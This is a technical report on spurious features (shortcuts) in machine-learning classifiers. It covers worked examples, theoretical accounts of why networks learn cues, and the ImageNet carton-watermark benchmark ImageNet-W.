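# Spurious features that appear under distribution shift: how they lower accuracy, and the benchmarks and methods used to study them

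## What a spurious feature is and how a test set can bring one in

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that tends to occur with a label in the training data but does not make the label true. A classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, and it can come to depend on such a feature. Its accuracy may then fall on inputs where the feature no longer occurs with the label, even if it did well on an ordinary test.

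*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives a well-known example as a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network learns to answer "cow" for green landscapes and "camel" for beige ones, which works for nearly every photograph in the collection. It then fails on pictures of cows on sandy beaches, which people find easy.

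The animal's body makes it a cow, so its shape is the core feature of this task. The grass is the spurious feature, or cue for short. Many papers say "shortcut" instead, and some say "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of its trainer's body (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *The Clever Hans Mirage*).

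### Training data, test data and ordinary training

Each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$. Training examples come from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}$, which determines how often each pair occurs, and test examples come from a distribution $P_{\text{test}}$. The test data are in-distribution (ID) if the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

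Researchers usually gather one pool of data, shuffle it and set part of it aside for testing, so the training and test data have almost the same distribution. The share of cows on grass is then about equal in both parts, and grass predicts "cow" about equally well in both. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a high test score whether the network used the cow itself. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling because it destroys information about which properties of the data hold across places and collectors.

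Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. This average does not depend on why an answer is right, and ERM tends to use a cue when the cue is easier to learn than the core feature.

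Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, put the distinction between the two features into symbols. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part such that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x_{\text{core}} \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x_{\text{core}} \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x_{\text{cue}} \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x_{\text{cue}} \mid y).$$

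Cows look the same in both sets, but the scenery behind them changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a different condition: during training the cue carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. If the animal's shape determines the label with certainty, the grass can't add information, so it fails the 2026 condition but meets the one from Barsbey and colleagues. The 2026 condition suits tasks in which the core feature leaves some doubt about the label, while the earlier one is a better fit for photographs that show the animal clearly.

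### Groups, and an average that hides one

Researchers study how a cue affects accuracy by grouping examples that share both a label and a cue value. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) defines one group for every such pair, so two animals and two backgrounds give four groups. A group label is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

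The figures below are invented. They describe a cow-and-camel classifier on an ID test set of 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Camels on sand | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

The average accuracy is 93.2% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. Cows on sand make up only 5% of the photographs, so they barely affect the average. If the classifier got every one of them wrong, it would still score 91.2%. A rule that ignored the animals and answered "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would score 90%.

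Now keep the classifier and change only the mix of photographs. With 250 from each group, the accuracy is the plain mean of the four percentages, 74%. Swap the backgrounds, so that nine cows in ten stand on sand and nine camels in ten on grass, and it is

$$0.45 \times 40\% + 0.45 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 98\% = 54.8\%.$$

Accuracy on a test set with any mix of these four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst-group accuracy. It falls to 40% only when the test set consists entirely of cows on sand. Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument for losses to show that the highest expected loss over infinitely many mixtures equals the highest expected loss among a few groups.

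The floor holds only while the photographs inside each group stay of the same kind, so it doesn't cover a cow on snow, which belongs to none of the four groups. It also covers only the cues that somebody annotated. When the worst group is small, the floor is also noisy. With 20 correct out of 50, for example, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

### Four ways a cue can change at test time

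A test set can differ from the training data in four ways with respect to a cue. The italicized names have the same meanings in the rest of the report.

An *added cue* is a spurious feature that appears on inputs that lacked it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a hypothetical collection in which photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature and photographs of landbirds never do. Adding the signature to a picture of a landbird doesn't change the correct label, so if the classifier's answer changes, the signature is the cause, because nothing else in the picture changed. The same problem can occur in unedited photographs when a cue associated with one class appears beside an object of another. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) give the example of bees sitting on a hummingbird feeder.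 In the training photographs the researchers examined, such feeders appear only with hummingbirds.

A *changed correlation* alters how often the cue and the label occur together, without changing the individual inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures and 90% of those from another, which is a mild shift. The correlation can also weaken until the background is unrelated to the animal, or reverse, so that grass appears mostly with camels. In the invented table, accuracy was 74% with the weakened correlation and 54.8% with the reversed one. Some test sets, including the benchmark *Spawrious* (2023), reverse the correlation on purpose.

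The third change is a *cue without its object*, such as a photograph of a bird feeder with no hummingbird near it. In the notation of Neuhaus and colleagues, these images are $S \setminus C_k$, where $S$ is the set of images that contain the cue and $C_k$ is the set of images that contain an object of class $k$. Often none of the classifier's labels is right for such an image. Accuracy then has no meaning, and the natural measure is how often the classifier predicts the missing object. An ordinary test set may contain no such images, so this failure can leave the test score unchanged.

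An *unseen value* is a value $v$ of the cue $a$ that occurs in the test set but never in training, so $P_{\text{train}}(a = v) = 0$ and $P_{\text{test}}(a = v) > 0$. In an example from *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a classifier learns to tell circles from squares on red and blue examples and is then tested on green ones. The paper also requires at least two values in training, because a classifier that has seen only one colour has had no chance to learn that colour does not matter. Training never tied green to either shape, so unlike a misleading red, it does not shift the classifier's answer in a direction predictable from the training data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the same situation "attribute generalization".

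These cases can overlap. Stamping the signature on every test photograph also removes its correlation with the label, because a mark that is always present cannot distinguish one class from another. It still counts as an added cue here because someone altered the inputs rather than choosing different ones. The cow on the beach is a changed correlation if beach and desert both count as "sand", and an unseen value if they count as separate backgrounds. Some shifts involve no cue, such as a change in the share of cows among the photographs, and how much those shifts lower accuracy is a separate, empirical question.

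### Disagreement over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two quantities move together by chance or because a third drives both, rather than because one causes the other. Machine learning papers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Of these, 126 (44%) objected that it failed to generalize to new data, 104 (36%) that it was irrelevant to the task, 80 (28%) that it was harmful, and 53 (18%) that it was unlike human judgement. Only 12 (4%) objected that it was not causal. A paper could give several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

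A non-causal correlation is often unreliable too. Grass does not cause cows, and a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows makes mistakes when they are on a beach. But a correlation can be non-causal and still dependable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Night-time brightness has no effect on the sea, but it would still predict the tides fairly well.

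Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews if the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only "amazing" has a causal effect on the label. Its correlation with the label is also more stable, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein thinks this partly reconciles the causal view of spurious features with the view based on stability, because non-causal correlations tend to be the ones that break when the data change. He also argues that no statistic computed from the data alone can identify these correlations, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject.

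Negation words are harder to classify. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, words like "not" are correlated with the label "contradiction", and researchers routinely list them as spurious. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compare them with a director's name in a film review, using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change that label to the one the feature is associated with. Both probabilities are low for a director's name, while "not" has a low probability of sufficiency but a high probability of necessity, because even a perfect reader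 needs the word to choose the right label. Their measure of spuriousness is one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both features count as spurious. They concede that a strict reading would make nearly every word in a language spurious too.

A correlation can be called "unstable" only relative to a specified set of settings. Bell and Wang observe that papers rarely specify one, and that every correlation fails under some conceivable distribution. "Harmful" has at least two senses. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature spurious once the classifier has learned it, and harmful only if it can trigger the class by itself when the object is absent. They add that people use context too. The other sense is social harm. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), an earlier version of Bell and Wang's study, gives the example of software that flags abusive comments. Abusive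 comments often mention minority groups, and that correlation is stable, but a classifier that relies on it penalizes innocent mentions of the same groups.

Researchers have not settled on a single formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* and propose their own, which compares how strongly a given model errs towards one feature relative to another. They prove that, if a core feature exists, every classifier that is right on some inputs and wrong on others has a shortcut feature by this definition. The definition is therefore too broad to separate the errors a cue causes from all other mistakes.

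From here on, this report uses "spurious" in a sense closest to that of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which defines the word relative to the task. A spurious feature, or cue, is correlated with a label in the training data but does not make the label true, given what the classifier's makers want it to recognize. If they wanted it to recognize habitats, the grass would be the core feature and the cow the cue. A feature can be spurious even if it correlates perfectly with the label in training, as a signature would if it appeared on every waterbird image and no landbird image. Negation words are also spurious when the task is to detect contradiction, because a "not" does not by itself make two sentences contradict each other. We still have to measure whether a trained classifier relies on a spurious feature and whether that reliance lowers its accuracy on a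 particular test set.

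## Why an added cue overturns a correct answer: a classifier worked by hand

An added cue can cut a classifier's accuracy nearly in half even if everything the classifier learned about its training data is true. In a small example, two classes, A and B, are equally common, and the core feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. The cue is a stamp in the corner of the picture, which appears on 30% of A inputs and 0.3% of B inputs. Within each class, the core feature is equally reliable with or without the stamp.

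### The arithmetic of one stamp

The most accurate classifier for these data answers A whenever A is the more probable class given both features. It can decide by the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is positive when A is more probable. Since the classes are balanced and the features are independent within each class, the log-odds are a sum of two terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{core} \mid A)}{P(\text{core} \mid B)} + \ln\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid A)}{P(\text{cue} \mid B)}$$

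The core feature contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ when it points to A and $-2.94$ when it points to B. A stamp contributes $\ln(0.30/0.003) = 4.61$, and a missing stamp contributes $\ln(0.70/0.997) = -0.35$. ERM with log loss approximates these values.

| Core points to | Stamp | Log-odds | Answer | Share of A inputs | Share of B inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | +7.55 | A | 28.5% | 0.015% |
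| A | absent | +2.59 | A | 66.5% | 4.985% |
| B | present | +1.66 | A | 1.5% | 0.285% |
| B | absent | −3.30 | B | 3.5% | 94.715% |

In the third row, the stamp outweighs the core feature, so the classifier predicts A. That is the right prediction for the training distribution, where 84% of inputs with this combination belong to A.

On an ID test, the classifier gets 96.5% of A and 94.7% of B right, or 95.6% overall. If the stamp is erased from every test input, the missing stamp's −0.35 is too small to outweigh the core feature, so the core feature decides every case and accuracy is 95%. If the stamp is instead put on every input, both possible sums are positive, so the classifier always answers A. It gets every B input wrong, and accuracy is 50%.

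The stamp is strong evidence when present, but removing it barely lowers accuracy because most inputs of both classes have no stamp, so its absence is weak evidence. A researcher who ran only the ID test and the removal test would see a difference of 0.6 percentage points and might conclude that the classifier hardly uses the stamp. The effect of a rarer stamp is even harder to notice. If it appears on 3% of A and 0.03% of B, ID accuracy is 95.06%, removing the stamp gives 95%, and adding it still gives 50%.

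With the stamp annotated, worst-group accuracy would be 0%, although a test set of 10,000 contains only about 15 stamped B inputs.

The stamp can overturn the core feature only if it is more than 19 times as common in A as in B, because 19 is the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05. A more reliable core feature raises this threshold. If the core feature is right more than about 99% of the time, a stamp that is 100 times as common in A as in B no longer changes any answer. Several cues that are independent within each class would each add a term.

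### When the core feature is never wrong

In many image tasks, the core feature nearly always indicates the correct label. For example, a bird's body shows whether it is a waterbird. Networks trained on such tasks still use the background. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens, using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in training and at test time. The cue takes two values, is independent of the core feature within each class, and occupies its own part of the input.

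The analysis concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results to get a score $f(x)$. Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$, and its margin is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the log loss drives it towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

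In the simplest version of the task, this classifier does not use the cue. Let the core feature equal $y$, and let the cue equal $y$ on most examples and $-y$ on the rest. The weights must satisfy $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{cue}} \geq 1$ for the majority and $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{cue}} \geq 1$ for the minority. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{cue}} = 0$, however rare the minority is. Correlation alone therefore does not explain the failure, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two further mechanisms.

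The first, a *geometric skew*, arises because real core features are harder to separate than a single number. In their experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, the norm (overall size) of the weights needed to separate the classes by the core feature grew with the number of training examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ be the norm needed for all the examples and $\lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert$ the much smaller norm needed for the minority alone. A classifier can then save on weights by letting the cue handle the majority and using the core feature mainly for the minority. With a cue of $\pm 1$, a simplified form of their theorem reads

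$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue lowers the margin of a majority example by twice that weight, so a margin of 1 drops to −0.2 or lower and the classifier gets the example wrong. If $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11, and the classifier still classifies the same example correctly after the flip.

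A *statistical skew* comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. In the simple task above, suppose the cue agrees with the label on a share $p$ of the examples. The first update raises the core weight by 1 and the cue weight by $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.8 for $p = 0.9$. Later updates could undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. For an exponential loss, the cue weight settles near $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.10$, while the core weight grows only like the logarithm of the training time $t$. The ratio of cue weight to core weight is about 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Flipping the cue at test time would not cause an error after either training time, but flipping it and making it much larger would.

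Both theorems hold only for linear classifiers, so Nagarajan and colleagues tested neural networks separately. To isolate the statistical skew, they made two copies of every training image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it does not change the geometry, but the networks still became more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

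In another experiment, they drew a line on every training photograph, so the line was not correlated with any class, and made it brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points. They attribute the fall to the line overlapping the part of the input that carries the core feature. A fall in accuracy after a mark is added is therefore not enough to show that the mark was correlated with a label in training.

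### Memorizing the exceptions

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a linear classifier can do worse than chance on the minority even when it has fewer weights than training examples. Each of their inputs has 300 numbers. One is the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was below 40%.

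The max-margin rule explains this, because it favours small weights:

1. A margin of 1 from the core feature alone takes a weight of 1. The cue gives the majority the same margin with a weight of only 0.1, because it is ten times as large.
2. That cue weight leaves the minority with a margin of −1, so each minority example needs 2 more from somewhere.
3. The noise can supply it. Each example has its own random noise vector, and weights built from the minority's vectors raise the minority's margins in proportion to the input dimension $d$. On all other examples their effect is random and grows only like $\sqrt{d}$.
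4. Leaving those fluctuations aside, correcting $k$ minority examples this way adds about $4k/d$ to the sum of squared weights, whereas the core feature alone costs 1. If $d$ is many times $k$, memorizing the exceptions is cheaper.

New minority examples have new noise, so the memorized correction does not help classify them. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the core feature if the minority is small, the cue is large enough and $d$ is at least a constant times $k \log(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but Puli and colleagues observed the same failure in a small neural network.

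They also prove that the problem disappears in this task if the classifier must give every training example the same margin and has fewer weights than examples. A cue that helps some examples and hurts others makes margins unequal, so its weight must be zero. They therefore designed training losses that penalize margins above a target. All four losses they tried gave higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on two photograph datasets and one dataset of online comments. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land and water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. These gains support the explanation, but the remaining errors suggest that unequal margins are only part of the cause in deep networks.

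The same idea may explain why training settings matter so much. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Puli and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They think large values of both keep margins from becoming more unequal. Barsbey and colleagues also find that large learning rates reduce reliance on cues. They observed single large updates that reset a neuron's growing use of the cue, and they presume that errors on examples where the cue doesn't match the label trigger these updates.

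### Features that are easy to learn

Margins explain which of two features a linear classifier relies on when it can use both equally well. But often the cue is related to the label more simply than the core feature is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in several bands.

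In one experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs among the test inputs had no effect on their answers. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues also built a synthetic task in which the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and the complex ones always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%, even on in-distribution data.

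Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, but only on a stylized dataset. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a mechanism for one such case. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear classifier can compute, and a third input is a cue that usually equals the label. In a two-layer network, the cue's weights grow exponentially from the start. The majority examples, where the cue equals the label, soon have large margins and hardly contribute to further updates, so the core feature gets too little signal to grow.

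As the number of inputs increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data that the network could learn the core feature if the cue were absent. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger minority, some neurons eventually learned the core feature while others kept the cue. But longer training does not always help. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove that simplicity bias gets stronger late in training on data with a similar pattern, and suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better.

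A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour indicated the class more reliably. This may be why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are common cues.

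Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann's synthetic inputs have no extra noise dimensions that a classifier could use to memorize exceptions, and their classes overlap, so no classifier can separate them perfectly. Hermann and colleagues do prove that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind, are biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, but the proof relies on approximations that treat the network as very wide.

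The simplicity account also has a counterexample. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes networks that could use either a linear or a nonlinear feature. They learned the nonlinear one when the linear one lay along an input direction to which the architecture responds weakly, so how easy a feature is to learn depends on the network.

### Cues that do no harm

If networks learn whichever features are easiest for them, a cue that is harder to learn than the core feature should do little harm. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, call a cue harmful for a given model if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task harder for that model, and benign otherwise. In one of their examples, the task is to sort numbers into even and odd, and every even number appears with a composite number in the corner and every odd number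 with a prime. Recognizing primes is harder than telling even from odd, so a network is unlikely to learn the cue.

They measure difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. They compute it by classifying each input at every layer by the training examples nearest to it at that layer. They then stack pairs of pictures, with the core feature below and a perfectly correlated cue above, and test a trained network with the cue blanked out.

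| Core feature (mean depth) | Cue (mean depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Vehicle photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Vehicle photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Vehicle photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

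With the cue blanked out, accuracy stayed above 98% whenever the cue was the harder feature. When the cue was the easier feature, accuracy fell to chance in two cases and to 68.8% in the third, where it varied by about 20 points between runs. But the stamp example shows that a classifier can pass a test that removes the cue and still fail when the cue is added. Showing the cue of the opposite class would have been a stricter test of the three cases where accuracy stayed high.

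Because networks learn easy features early in training and in their first layers, a harmful cue can be detectable soon after training begins. Murali and colleagues put a white patch on images of ten Japanese characters, at a different position for each character. Mean prediction depth fell from about 5 layers to about 1, and the network classified only about 8% of unpatched images correctly, compared with 98% for a network trained without patches. In their experiments, the peak at low prediction depths appeared within two passes through the data. Such a peak is a warning but not proof of a harmful cue, because a core feature can also be easy to learn, so someone still has to check what the early layers respond to.

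A cue can also harm one model but not another. When the position of a white patch revealed the label, a network that uses position learned the cue, while one that ignores position was unaffected.

The amount of training data also affects which feature a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on $N$ examples. A complex feature takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so it gives a shorter total only when there are enough examples for the bits it saves on corrections to exceed the difference. For example, with invented figures, a feature that takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example gives a shorter total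 once there are more than 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two kinds of cue. The first, colour, was easy to learn but less reliable than the digit's shape, and networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. The second was a set of watermarks that a network had to memorize one by one. With moderate amounts of data, networks relied on shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which predicted the label better. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

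## ImageNet: watermarks added to photographs, and cues shown without their object

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Its standard version has 1,000 classes. Most classes have about 1,300 training photographs, and each has 50 validation photographs, which usually serve as the test set. Researchers can use two other test sets to check whether ImageNet classifiers rely on cues. ImageNet-W adds a cue to every validation photograph. Spurious ImageNet consists of photographs that contain a cue but not the object it usually accompanies.

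### The carton watermark

Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of a contact there. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) examined ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with saliency maps. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, and for cartons they highlighted the watermark. Because the watermark lies on top of the box, the maps alone could not show which of the two the network was using.

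Others had found the cue before Li and colleagues presented it as a new discovery. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) also credits *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which screened ImageNet's classes for such artifacts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes the same behaviour in an older network, VGG-16, and adds that carton photographs often also have a web address or timestamp in the bottom-right corner.

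The validation set hid the problem because none of its 50 carton photographs has the watermark. ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation photographs. Anyone who checked the class separately could have seen this, but carton is one of 1,000 classes, so raising its accuracy to 76% would have added less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall score. Ordinary photographs of the other classes revealed little of the problem, as with the stamp in the worked example.

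Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W by writing 捷径捷径捷径, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, in half-transparent white across the middle of every validation photograph. The characters are 36 pixels high on a picture 224 pixels square, so the text is nearly as wide as the picture and covers about 15% of its area.

They report the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the rise in accuracy on the carton photographs, where a watermark should help only if the classifier uses it as evidence for "carton".

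| Model | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark (points) | Rise in mean probability of "carton" (points) | Rise in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | 1.20 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | 0.43 | 30 |
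| SWAG ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | 0.35 | 18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Web images with captions | 76.5% | −4.4 | 0.01 | 12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, also web images with captions | 77.9% | −3.6 | 0.03 | 16 |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models in the main comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7 points. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50. It had the same training data as ResNet-50 and almost the same ordinary accuracy, but its accuracy fell only a third as much. Its carton accuracy rose nearly as much as ResNet-50's, so it had also learned the cue.

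CLIP learns to match images with captions and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Its carton accuracy still rose by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight of the 50 photographs. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection used to train some CLIP models, which would explain how CLIP learned the same cue. They repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs for the same classes. ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points there, but two of the CLIP models showed no rise in carton accuracy. ImageNetV2 has only ten carton photographs, so the CLIP result is weak evidence about whether those models rely on the watermark.

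### How much of the loss comes from the cue

Some of these losses may come from the watermark covering part of the object. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, while its mean probability for "carton" rose only from 0.07% to 7.63%. These numbers measure different things, because the network can answer "carton" with a probability of 30% if no other class gets more. But if "carton" explained the whole loss, its average probability on the newly misclassified photographs could not exceed 29%. That is possible with 1,000 classes, but low enough to suggest that many of the wrong answers were other classes. The evidence is clearer for CLIP, whose mean probability for "carton" hardly changed, so almost none of its loss of 4 to 5 points came from answering "carton".

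The watermark can also cause wrong answers other than "carton". Bykov and colleagues put random text on 998 ImageNet photographs and recorded how each class output of 20 networks responded. They measured the response by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked photograph gets a higher output than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means the output does not respond to the watermark. Chinese characters raised the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton", and lowered the outputs for some other classes. In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, mainly on classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

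Two studies of networks' internal units support this. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a unit that responds to text on images, and the 500 images that activate it most strongly come from only a fraction of the classes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) finds that the class "safe" in a VGG-16 network shares watermark detectors with several other classes. Switching off the 20 most relevant detectors showed that they helped the network recognize safes but did not determine its answer.

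In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with other texts, which helps to separate the cue from the covering.

| Text on the photographs | Change in accuracy (points) | Rise in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, Chinese | −26.6 | 40 |
| "One two three four five six", Chinese | −6.1 | 22 |
| "Shortcut" twice, Korean | −12.3 | 34 |
| "Shortcut", Japanese | −2.7 | 18 |
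| "Shortcut", English | −6.4 | 8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut", Arabic | −7.8 | 4 |

The English and Arabic texts barely affected carton accuracy, so the 5.5 to 7.8 points of overall accuracy lost with them roughly indicate how much any writing across a photograph lowers accuracy. The standard watermark lowered it by about 20 points more. Some of that difference may come from its dense characters, which hide more of the picture than the simple strokes of the Chinese numerals do. Japanese text raised carton accuracy more than Arabic text did (18 points against 4) but lowered overall accuracy less (2.7 points against 7.8).

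Li and colleagues conclude that the watermark's presence matters rather than its content. This conclusion fits the carton column better than the accuracy column, where the results for two Chinese texts differ by 20 points. A mark with equally dense strokes that did not look like writing would have been a useful control.

### Training with random watermarks

The best evidence on this question comes from a remedy. Li and colleagues overlaid random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters on ImageNet's training photographs, varying their number, size and position, and trained on these copies together with the originals. In the copies, the added text no longer predicted any class. They kept ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained only its final layer. The loss from the watermark shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, and the rise in carton accuracy from 30 to 14 points. Accuracy without a watermark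 stayed almost the same, at 76.3% instead of 76.4%. (The starting gap is 25.4 rather than 26.7 because the comparison network also had its final layer retrained.)

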